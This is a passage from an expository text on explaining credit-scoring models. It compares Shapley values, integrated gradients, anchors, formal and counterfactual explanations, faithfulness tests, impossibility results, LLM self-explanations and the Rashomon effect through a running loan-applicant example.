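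| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only debt known | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only applications known | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Both known | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of debt | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Shapley value of applications | 0 | 0.08 |

With conditional filling-in, a feature the model never uses gets 40% of the credit because it is evidence about a feature the model does use. Chen and colleagues mention a real model that predicts mortality without using body mass index (BMI). Its conditional Shapley values still gave BMI high importance, because BMI correlates with features the model did use, such as arm circumference.

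*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only conditional filling-in is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Another argument for conditional filling-in is that the marginal method creates people who could hardly exist, such as someone who weighs 50 kilograms and has a BMI of 40, which would make them about 1.12 metres tall. The training data included nobody like that, so the model's prediction may be meaningless.

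The choice depends on what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for finding out how a model uses its inputs, and conditional values for finding out what information it relies on. The applicant needs the marginal version, because making fewer credit applications would not change her score. A lender checking for proxies may prefer the conditional version, which can assign a contribution to ethnicity even if it is not one of the model's inputs.

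The term "SHAP value" doesn't specify which version was calculated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but suggested assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation, which amounts to filling in missing features from their marginal distribution. The word "interventional" is also ambiguous. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* uses it for the marginal version, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a version that accounts for causal relationships among the features. The causal version requires a causal graph, which lenders rarely have.

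### When SHAP and an interpretable model agree

For a purely additive model, SHAP with marginal filling-in gives the same contributions as the model itself. Write the model as $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, with one curve per feature. By the condition on weighted sums, the method can treat each curve separately. The debt curve changes only when debt becomes known, so debt gets all the credit for it and the other features get none. The result is

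$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-E[f_j(X_j)],$$

which is also the contribution that an EBM without pairs reports, because its curves are already centred on their averages. If the curve is a straight line with slope $w_j$, this becomes $w_j(x_j-E[X_j])$, as Lundberg and Lee note. (They give the model's intercept as the starting value, but the contributions add up only if they start from the average prediction.)

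For the four-feature scorecard, SHAP therefore returns the contributions already calculated relative to the average past applicant, such as −0.05 × (42 − 30) = −0.6 for debt. The lender gains nothing by running SHAP on a scorecard or on an EBM without pairwise terms.

The agreement does not hold if SHAP explains the probability instead of the log-odds, because the contributions don't add up on the probability scale. It also does not hold if SHAP fills in missing features conditionally on the known ones. Filling them in this way gave credit applications a contribution of 0.08, even though the model was additive and ignored them.

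Pairs of features cause disagreement too. Earlier, an EBM gave the applicant −0.9 for her missed payment, −0.7 for her debt and −0.5 for the combination. If the combination's score averages to zero whenever one or both features are unknown, SHAP splits the −0.5 evenly and reports −1.15 for the missed payment and −0.95 for the debt. The total is still right, but the two numbers don't show that part of the effect depends on having both problems at once.

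### Adding up slopes along a path

Developers of deep networks often explain predictions with gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. A single gradient can miss an important feature. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as the input increases further. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output isn't 0.

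Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem with integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a reference case $x'$ to the actual case $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program averages a feature's gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line, then multiplies the average by the total change in the feature to get that feature's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the two predictions. For the applicant, the lender might start from a typical approved customer and gradually raise the debt ratio from 24% to 42% while moving the other features in step toward her values. For an additive model, this gives the same contributions as the scorecard, measured relative to that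 customer.

The reference case also affects the answer here. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, but then any pixel that is black in the actual image gets no credit. The straight path from the reference to the actual input can also pass through inputs that make no sense, such as half a missed payment. The method needs a model with useful gradients, so it doesn't suit boosted trees, whose output changes in sudden steps.

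Even with the same reference case, integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two numbers, which are 0 and 0 in the reference case and 1 and 3 in the actual case. Along the straight path between the two cases, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attribute the whole output to it. Shapley values attribute half to each number, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". However, integrated gradients need much less computation for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even one of the orderings used to compute Shapley values takes 10,000 runs of the network.

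### Rules that keep the prediction the same

None of these methods shows which facts about the applicant were enough for a refusal. LIME's inventors later developed anchors for this purpose. An anchor is a short rule, such as "missed a payment in the past year and has a debt ratio of at least 42%", under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The program builds the rule one condition at a time. It generates random applicants who satisfy each candidate rule and counts how many of them the model refuses. The user sets a minimum precision $\tau$, often 95%, and the rule $R$ must satisfy

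$$P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }R\bigr)\ge\tau.$$

To save time, the program tests the most promising candidate rules on more samples than the others, a strategy known as bandit search. Random sampling makes the results unstable, according to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026). A second run may therefore produce a different rule for the same applicant.

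The example rule has exceptions if the model is the four-feature scorecard. Someone with a missed payment, a debt ratio of 42%, no recent credit applications and an income of $88,000 would just reach the cut-off. If such people make up 3% of the samples, the rule has a precision of 97% and the program accepts it.

A formal explanation holds without exception. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) define a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, as a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that dropping any value from the set would lose the guarantee.

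The applicant's refusal has two such explanations under the scorecard, assuming that income has no upper limit and that debt and credit applications can be as low as zero. The first is her missed payment, debt and income. These three facts guarantee a refusal because her score would be −0.8 even with no credit applications. The second is her debt, income and credit applications. Without the missed payment, her score would be −0.1, which is still a refusal.

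Both explanations are correct, but neither closely matches her list of contributions. Both include her income, even though it raised her score, because an income of $113,000 would have got her the loan. One omits her missed payment, the largest contribution. Formal explanations tend to include facts that an anchor would leave out, because a logical guarantee has to cover even very unusual applicants.

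A lender can easily check a guarantee for a scorecard by setting each free feature to its most favourable value and calculating one score. For a decision tree, the lender checks whether all the leaves the applicant could still reach have the same outcome. Guarantees are much harder to check for a neural network. Many networks consist of units that either pass on their input or output zero, so 50 units can be on or off in $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case every known method takes exponentially longer as the network grows.

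A program can find a minimal set by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time, which takes one check per feature. Finding the smallest possible set can take many more checks, because the result depends on the order of removal. Formal explanations are therefore practical for small models but seem far from practical for a network as large as TabPFN-3.5.

### The closest case with a different outcome

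A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a set of changes that would have got her the loan. State and colleagues credit Wachter and colleagues with introducing the standard search, which looks for an altered case $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

Here $y'$ is the outcome she wants, $d$ measures the distance between the altered case and her actual one, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing the desired outcome. Raising $\lambda$ forces the search to find a case that gets the loan, while the distance term keeps the changes small.

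The advice depends largely on the choice of $d$. In the scorecard example, we can leave the missed payment unchanged and measure the other changes in standard deviations, which are 12 points for the debt ratio, $20,000 for income and two for credit applications. If $d$ is the sum of the changes, the search minimizes it by changing only the debt ratio, from 42% to 16%. If $d$ is the sum of the squared changes, one large change adds more to $d$ than several moderate ones, so the search returns a debt ratio of about 25%, an income of about $67,000 and four credit applications instead of five.

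Many applicants could do neither. Developers therefore add actionability constraints, which rule out changes a person can't make, such as getting younger or erasing a missed payment. Plausibility constraints keep the altered case realistic. The second suggestion leaves out the link between income and the debt ratio. The higher income alone would lower the ratio to about 30%, so she would have to pay off much less debt than the suggestion implies. A search can account for this if it includes the relationship between the two features.

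Some programs return several different counterfactuals so that people can choose the changes they would find easiest. Programs can also use solvers for logical or linear constraints. In State and colleagues' REASONX, users can write facts about the world as linear constraints and leave some features unspecified. In their example, a decision tree predicts whether water is liquid from the temperature of a room plus the extra heat from a heater. If the room is at −10°C, REASONX calculates that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. This reasoning is exact for decision trees, but for an opaque model REASONX has to use a tree that imitates the model, so its answers can be wrong where the two differ.

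Like the other methods, counterfactuals can't tell the applicant whether the decision was right, which matters if she wants to appeal.

### Faster explanations for tabular foundation models

SHAP is especially slow for tabular foundation models because each altered applicant needs a new prediction, and the network normally processes all the lender's old loans for every prediction. The old loans don't change, so the program can store the results of processing them and reuse those results for each altered applicant. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that this makes SHAP up to 120 times faster. The newer TabPFN-3.5 also stores these results, and Prior Labs says they take up about as much memory as in TabPFN-3, although the newer network has roughly four times as many adjustable numbers.

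Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built the explanation into the network. Their model, ShapPFN, outputs a baseline and one contribution per feature, which sum to the prediction. During training, some features are hidden, and the network is penalised if the remaining contributions don't add up to its average prediction when the hidden features' values are drawn from their marginal distribution. On 14 datasets with few features, ShapPFN took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for Kernel SHAP, and its contributions closely matched Kernel SHAP's ($R^2$ = 0.96). Without the penalty, the same network's contributions were a poor match ($R^2$ = 0.18), even though they still added up to its predictions.

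ShapPFN's prediction is a sum, as a GAM's is, but ShapPFN is not a GAM because it calculates the contribution of debt from the applicant's whole record. The same debt ratio can therefore contribute different amounts for different people, so no single curve can show the effect of debt. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions. Its average AUC was 0.848, compared with 0.872 for TabPFN v2, an older version of Prior Labs' model, so a lender would give up some accuracy for the speed.

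Olsen and Christensen instead use TabPFN to explain other models. Conditional Shapley values need the expected prediction for each set of known features, and estimating these used to involve either training a separate model for each set or generating many artificial cases. TabPFN can estimate them without further training. For each set, it receives past cases with only those features, and the opaque model's predictions as the outcomes. On a dataset with eight features, this cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes and made the estimates slightly more accurate, though only the faster run used a graphics processor. A dataset with 14 features has 16,384 sets, and TabPFN still took three days. It was slightly less accurate there than methods that use trees, probably because the model it was explaining also consisted of trees.

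Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, try to explain predictions without access to the model. They trained a network on artificial datasets to estimate Shapley values from people's features and the predictions they received. An outsider could use it to study a lender that keeps its model secret. In tests on 11 real datasets with random forests as the hidden models, the correlation between its estimates and the true SHAP values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. It generally did worse with more features, and it often got the relative sizes of the contributions wrong.

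More training might improve those figures, but it couldn't remove the basic difficulty that Fonseca and Stoyanovich point out, which is that two models can make identical predictions and have different Shapley values. Their network therefore estimates the contributions that are most likely given the data, which they describe as "true to the data" rather than true to the model. These estimates could help a journalist or regulator decide which lenders to investigate, but they can't answer the applicant's question about whether her lender's model refused her because of her debt.

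## Do post-hoc explanations describe the model correctly?

Suppose the lender runs SHAP on its opaque model, and SHAP ranks debt as the largest influence on the applicant's score. Anyone could check such a ranking for the scorecard by following its arithmetic, but nobody can follow the opaque model's arithmetic. The lender therefore has to test the ranking indirectly, usually by changing something, such as an input, and seeing whether the result fits the explanation.

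*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found more than 400 automatic measures of explanation quality in 362 publications. It sorted them into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness. Half of the groups draw on five or fewer publications, and eight draw on only one. Few measures come with a threshold for a good score, and researchers don't agree on how to combine several scores into one. If a developer reports that a method's explanations are 92% faithful without naming the test, readers therefore learn very little.

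### Changing the input

A deletion test replaces the features an explanation names with neutral values, such as those of a typical approved customer. If the features mattered, the predicted risk should fall sharply. An insertion test starts with every feature at its neutral value and restores the original values of only the named features, which should bring back most of the predicted risk.

The two tests can favour different explanations. Suppose the opaque model ignores income and gives these risks:

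| Values taken from the applicant's file | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Missed payment, debt and applications | 0.50 |
| Missed payment and applications | 0.45 |
| Missed payment and debt | 0.30 |
| Debt only | 0.25 |
| Applications only | 0.10 |
| None | 0.10 |

One employee says the main reason was her debt, and another says it was her credit applications. The deletion test supports the second employee, because deleting her debt lowers the risk by 0.05 and deleting her applications lowers it by 0.20. The insertion test supports the first, because her debt alone raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.25 and her applications alone don't raise it. In this model, applications affect the risk only in combination with something else.

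Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. Two of them are versions of deletion and insertion. The third, infidelity, tests whether an explanation predicts the size of each change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

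Here $s$ is the model's output, $I$ is a random change to the applicant's features $x$, and $\phi$ holds the explanation's weights. A lower value is better, but the result depends on which changes the tester tries. In the earlier model, the risk is flat above a debt ratio of 35% and falls by 0.02 for each percentage point below that. If the ratio starts at 42%, a weight of zero on debt is exactly right for a cut of five points but wrong for a cut of 20 points, which lowers the risk by 0.26 and so requires a weight of 0.013 per point.

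A more familiar objection to deletion is that it produces inputs unlike any the model saw in training. If a third of a photograph's pixels are greyed out, the model's score may fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. Some researchers also delete the features from the training data and retrain the model, but then they are testing a different model. Deletion can also miss a feature the model uses. If the lender records debt in two columns, replacing one may barely change the prediction because the model can still use the other.

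Developers can avoid the problem of strange inputs by training the model on inputs with parts removed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model to fill in masked words, so inputs that use a mask to mark missing information resemble its training data. This doesn't help a lender whose model was already trained without masks.

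### Copies, neighbours and planted answers

Another way to check an explanation is to measure how closely a surrogate, a simple model trained to copy the opaque one, matches the opaque model's predictions. A surrogate can match them closely and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone with many recent applications and doesn't use debt. Half of all applicants have made many applications, half have high debt, and 90% of those with many applications have high debt. A surrogate that refuses everyone with high debt will agree with the model on 90% of applicants, although it relies on a feature the model never uses. Testing the surrogate separately on the 5% of applicants who have high debt and few applications would reveal the mistake, because it refuses all of them and the model refuses none.

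Stability tests check whether nearly identical applicants get similar explanations. Passing doesn't show that a method is faithful to the model, since a method that gave "debt" as the explanation for every applicant would pass. A faithful method can also fail, because its explanations should change wherever the model changes abruptly, as a decision tree does at each split. Schuster and Boge still regard consistency as a precondition for trusting a method, and they count agreement between several methods as evidence only if each one already gives consistent results across related cases.

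The most common approach, with 119 publications in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, is to compare the explanation with a known answer. Researchers may generate data from a known rule, train a model on it, and check whether the explanation recovers the rule. But the model may have learned a different rule that works almost as well, in which case a faithful explanation would fail the test. The same problem arises when doctors mark the signs of disease on an X-ray and researchers compare the marks with an explanation. An explanation that correctly showed a network relying on laterality markers would score badly, because those markers are not signs of disease. Oh and Jin point out that such a comparison supports the explanation only if the model gets the phenomenon right.

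Researchers can avoid this by testing a method on a model whose calculation they can read. SHAP with marginal filling-in passes this test on the four-feature scorecard because it returns the scorecard's own contributions. But this is weak evidence that it would correctly describe a network in which hundreds of features interact.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's prediction. They took networks such as Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, starting nearest the output. After each step they compared the new map with the original. In a second test,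 they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, which left it able only to guess on new images.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks had become random, the outline of a bird remained visible, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed that the signs of the contributions had changed enough to bring their rank correlation with the original map to about zero.

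Later work has qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found again that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and passed the test. Failing on one dataset therefore doesn't discredit a method on all data. Passing is also weak evidence, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass because its output would change whenever the weights did.

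The lender can run the second test on its own records by shuffling the repayment outcomes among borrowers, retraining the model and running SHAP again. If the applicant's list stays much the same, she cannot use it to find out what the model learned from past defaults.

### When methods disagree

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and that the method one measure ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. The explanations also conflict, which Krishna and colleagues call the disagreement problem. This happened even with the applicant's scorecard, where the choice of reference point determined whether her missed payment or her debt ranked first.

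In that case neither ranking was wrong. But researchers can sometimes test a ranking by changing a feature and measuring the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did so for 116 features that a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into simpler parts, had found inside a language model. The size of SHAP's contributions correlated only modestly with the size of the measured effects (0.26 in a linear setting and 0.28 with a small network). SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effects in either setting, but in the linear setting the model's own weights did, with a correlation of 0.41.

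When explanations disagree, a lender can choose the one it likes best. A dishonest lender could also design a model whose explanations hide its bias. LIME and SHAP work mostly by running the model on made-up applicants, many of whom look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a lender could exploit this with a model that applies a biased rule to realistic applicants and a harmless rule to the rest. The explanations then mostly describe the harmless rule. An auditor could still find the bias by comparing the model's decisions for real applicants who are alike except for their ethnicity.

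Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, list this and other failures. They argue that the underlying problem is that a short explanation of one prediction can't reveal much about an arbitrarily complicated function, not that the methods are bad.

### What a contribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known proof of this kind. It concerns questions about what would happen if a feature changed a little, such as whether the applicant's risk would fall if she paid off some debt. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference data. Linear here means that if the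 model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own curve.

Two further assumptions are that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range and be piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

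Now suppose the applicant wants to decide between two hypotheses, that her risk rises with debt near 42% and that it falls. She may use any rule she likes, as long as it relies only on the contributions. Let specificity be her chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis, and sensitivity her chance of correctly accepting the second, each for the model on which her rule does worst. The theorem states that

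$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the contributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. For example, a model might have the debt ratio as its only feature, with reference data in which half the borrowers have a ratio of 20% and half have 30%. If the model gives these borrowers a risk of 0.30 and gives the applicant, whose ratio is 42%, a risk of 0.50, her debt contributes 0.20. That contribution is the same whether the risk rises or falls by 0.01 for each point of debt between 37% and 47%, but paying off a little debt would help her in the first case and hurt her in the second. If the risk rises near 42% but the reference borrowers get 0.60, her debt contributes −0.10, although reducing it slightly would still help.

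A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three sets of images. For 20 cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the model's output. They then used the contributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. With SHAP and integrated gradients, these predictions were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

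Their alternative is to run the model many times. Under their assumptions, finding out whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels could take about 20,000 runs. Answering the applicant's question takes only 18, one for each whole-number debt ratio from 41% down to 24%, and the lender can send her the results.

Günther and colleagues extend the argument to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would allow. This requirement is weak, but if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values don't meet it. Anchors with a precision below 100% don't either, because an anchor with 97% precision allows exceptions in 3% of the cases it covers, and these could include the people most like the applicant. A counterfactual that merely gets a different outcome also fails, because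 it describes only one other point. Gradients are uninformative if the model's slope can change arbitrarily fast.

SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals become informative if the model is a tree with a fixed maximum depth. Gradients become informative if the model's slope and the rate at which that slope changes are both limited. An anchor without exceptions is informative even for very deep trees, because everyone it covers gets the same prediction.

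The result also applies to GAMs whose curves can have any number of steps, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The limitation therefore extends beyond opaque models. With an EBM, however, the lender can also show the applicant the whole curve.

These proofs allow for models far stranger than most that lenders would train, so they don't show that a typical SHAP value misleads people about a typical credit model. But a lender that wants to rely on its model being less strange has to know something about that model, for instance that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, and has to tell the applicant that too.

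### Credit for a feature that makes no difference

Shapley values can also conflict with the logical sense of a reason. Huang and Marques-Silva constructed models in which a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient reason gets a larger Shapley value than a feature that belongs to one.

Suppose a model gives everyone with a recent missed payment a risk of 0.50, however many applications they have made. Without a missed payment, the risk is 0.60 for people with many applications and 0.20 for people with few. Half of all applicants have a missed payment, half have made many applications, and the two are unrelated. Our applicant has a missed payment and has made many applications.

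| Known about the applicant | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| Missed payment only | 0.50 |
| Applications only | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.50 |

If her missed payment becomes known first, it adds 0.05 and her applications add nothing. In the other order, her applications add 0.10 and her missed payment subtracts 0.05. Averaging the two orders gives her missed payment a Shapley value of zero and her applications a value of 0.05. Yet her missed payment guarantees a risk of 0.50 regardless of her applications.

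The calculation is correct. Shapley values average over situations in which the missed payment is unknown, and in those situations her applications matter. An employee who told her that her applications were the main reason would be correctly answering a question about applicants in general, but she would probably take the answer as advice. This example uses marginal filling-in, so the problem isn't limited to conditional filling-in, which can credit features the model never uses.

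### Language models that give their own reasons

A lender that used a language model to assess applications could ask the model why it refused someone, but a model can give a convincing reason that it didn't rely on. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding irrelevant features to a prompt can bias a model's written reasoning, and that Madsen and colleagues found in 2024 that the explanations of every model they tested had low faithfulness. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, changing how a task was framed shifted statements such as "I'm uncertain", although the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same.

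Recent tests use the same logic as deletion and insertion. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one that adds a single detail to a prompt. In its example, a model judges a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report, then judges it again with the word "secretly" added. The new explanation should mention the secrecy if the judgment changes and leave it out otherwise. A lender could similarly add a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity and check whether the decision changes without the explanation mentioning the name.

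*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the success rate.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. In its experiments, other models predicted how a language model would behave, and seeing that model's explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Model size helped only up to a modest level of ability. Earlier, in 2025, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, but Matton and colleagues found the opposite.

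So the stated reasons contain enough information about the model to predict its outputs better than chance, which is Zerilli's standard. But an applicant can't rely on them to learn whether a particular reason decided her case, since even the best explanations left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A judgment that changed after someone added "secretly" to the prompt might have changed anyway. Running each version of the prompt many times would address this problem, but the paper also raises the concern that asking a model to explain its decision may alter the decision, which repetition would not fix.

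### How far the replies go

Shanklin and colleagues leave open the possibility of faithful explanations, but they argue that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. A list of features is ambiguous because it could mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. A developer should therefore first decide what the explanation claims, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results.

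They try this out on a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining credit refusals to applicants. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and an approved customer's, then reports the features that contributed most. Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone just above the approval line rather than with the very strong profile in the bank's illustration, because she needs to know where she fell short of approval.

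The effects of interactions between features are harder to attribute. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 to each feature in the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either feature in the pair would remove the whole 4. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it. Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would avoid this problem but create another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are. Correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither any weight.

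Stating the question explains much of the disagreement between methods and lets an outsider check the answer. But it doesn't determine which question a lender should answer, so a lender could pick one that suits it. Some methods also can't answer some questions, even when the questions are stated clearly. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies when a lender uses only SHAP values to answer what would happen if the applicant paid off some debt.

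Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating explanations as statistics. A SHAP value summarises a function much as an average summarises a set of numbers, and either can be correct without being useful. To be useful, a statistic needs an interpretation, meaning a clear relationship to a question that people ask. They think counterfactuals and anchors have an interpretation but feature contributions don't, because different methods meant to measure importance give very different results.

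This seems right about what a SHAP value is, and it explains how a correct number can mislead. Bordt and colleagues point out that even scientists often misread p-values, which have a precise meaning. An applicant who gets a list of contributions in a letter is unlikely to do better. A clear interpretation isn't sufficient either. Later work by Günther and colleagues, including Bordt and von Luxburg, proves that an anchor with exceptions, however clear its meaning, may reveal nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

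Formal guarantees give the strongest support for an explanation's correctness because they rule out exceptions. If the lender can prove that the applicant's missed payment, debt and income ensure a refusal whatever her other features are, that statement needs no separate faithfulness score. The proof doesn't show whether the refusal was reasonable, and such proofs are practical mainly for scorecards, small trees and small networks.

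With a larger model, the lender can still check a narrow claim by running the model. Before telling the applicant that a debt ratio of 25% would have got her the loan, the lender can enter 25% with the rest of her file and see whether the model approves her. That would not show that 24% or 26% would also have worked, so the lender should test every figure it intends to mention.

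## What if equally accurate models give different reasons?

Running the lender's model on other figures tests claims about that model only, and the lender could have used a different one. Suppose it tries three very simple models on its old loans, and each is wrong about 20% of the borrowers:

- The first refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40%.
- The second refuses anyone who made more than four credit applications in the past six months.
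- The third refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past six months.

The first model refuses our applicant because of her 42% debt ratio, and the second because of her five applications. The third approves her because she last missed a payment seven months ago. Anyone can read these models, so each explanation is faithful, but the lender has no reason in its records to prefer one model to another.

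In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. A Rashomon set contains all the models in a class that are nearly as good as the best one. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the class and $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, such as its error rate, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}L(g)+\varepsilon\}.$$

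If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, the set includes every model in the class that is wrong on at most 21%. Definitions vary slightly. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) measure the margin from a reference model, which could be one already in use. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the margin as a proportion of the best loss.

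A lender shouldn't set the margin to zero, because a model that does slightly worse on old loans may do better on new ones. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a margin wide enough to probably include the model that will perform best in use.

### How much can equally accurate models disagree?

Models in the set may make the same predictions for different reasons, or they may make different predictions, which Marx and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. When the outcome is yes or no, two models disagree about a borrower only if exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about 20 borrowers out of 100, they disagree about 20 + 20 = 40 borrowers when they have no mistakes in common, and about none when they make exactly the same mistakes. In general, if their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and both are wrong on a share $b$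 of cases, they disagree on a share $e_1+e_2-2b$.

Marx and colleagues measure this disagreement in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender switched to another model in the set. It can't exceed twice the best error rate plus $\varepsilon$. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set, and it can be much larger. In one of their examples, 100 cases fall into four groups of 25, and no linear model can get all four groups right. Each of four models is wrong about a different group. Any two of these models disagree about 50 cases, but every case gets conflicting predictions from some pair.

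They then measured ambiguity and discrepancy for linear models on eight datasets about rearrest and failure to appear in court in the United States. With a margin of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On a COMPAS dataset where the best model was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The best model predicted that one person in that dataset would be rearrested, but another model with the same error rate predicted that the person would not be. The best model gave being 25 or younger a weight of 0.5, and the other model gave it a weight of 10.3.

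Rearrest is hard to predict, so models with similar accuracy can disagree in many cases. If a lender's best model had an error rate of 5%, discrepancy could not exceed 11% with the same margin.

Models that make the same yes-or-no prediction in every case can also give different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which a model with an AUC of 0.89 estimates one person's risk at 40.0%, while a model with an AUC of 0.88 estimates it at 9.3%. A lender that used such estimates to set interest rates would offer that person very different loans depending on which model it used.

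### Exploring the set

A Rashomon set usually contains too many models to list. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that researchers therefore sample from it or search it for models with particular properties, although they can list the whole set for some model classes.

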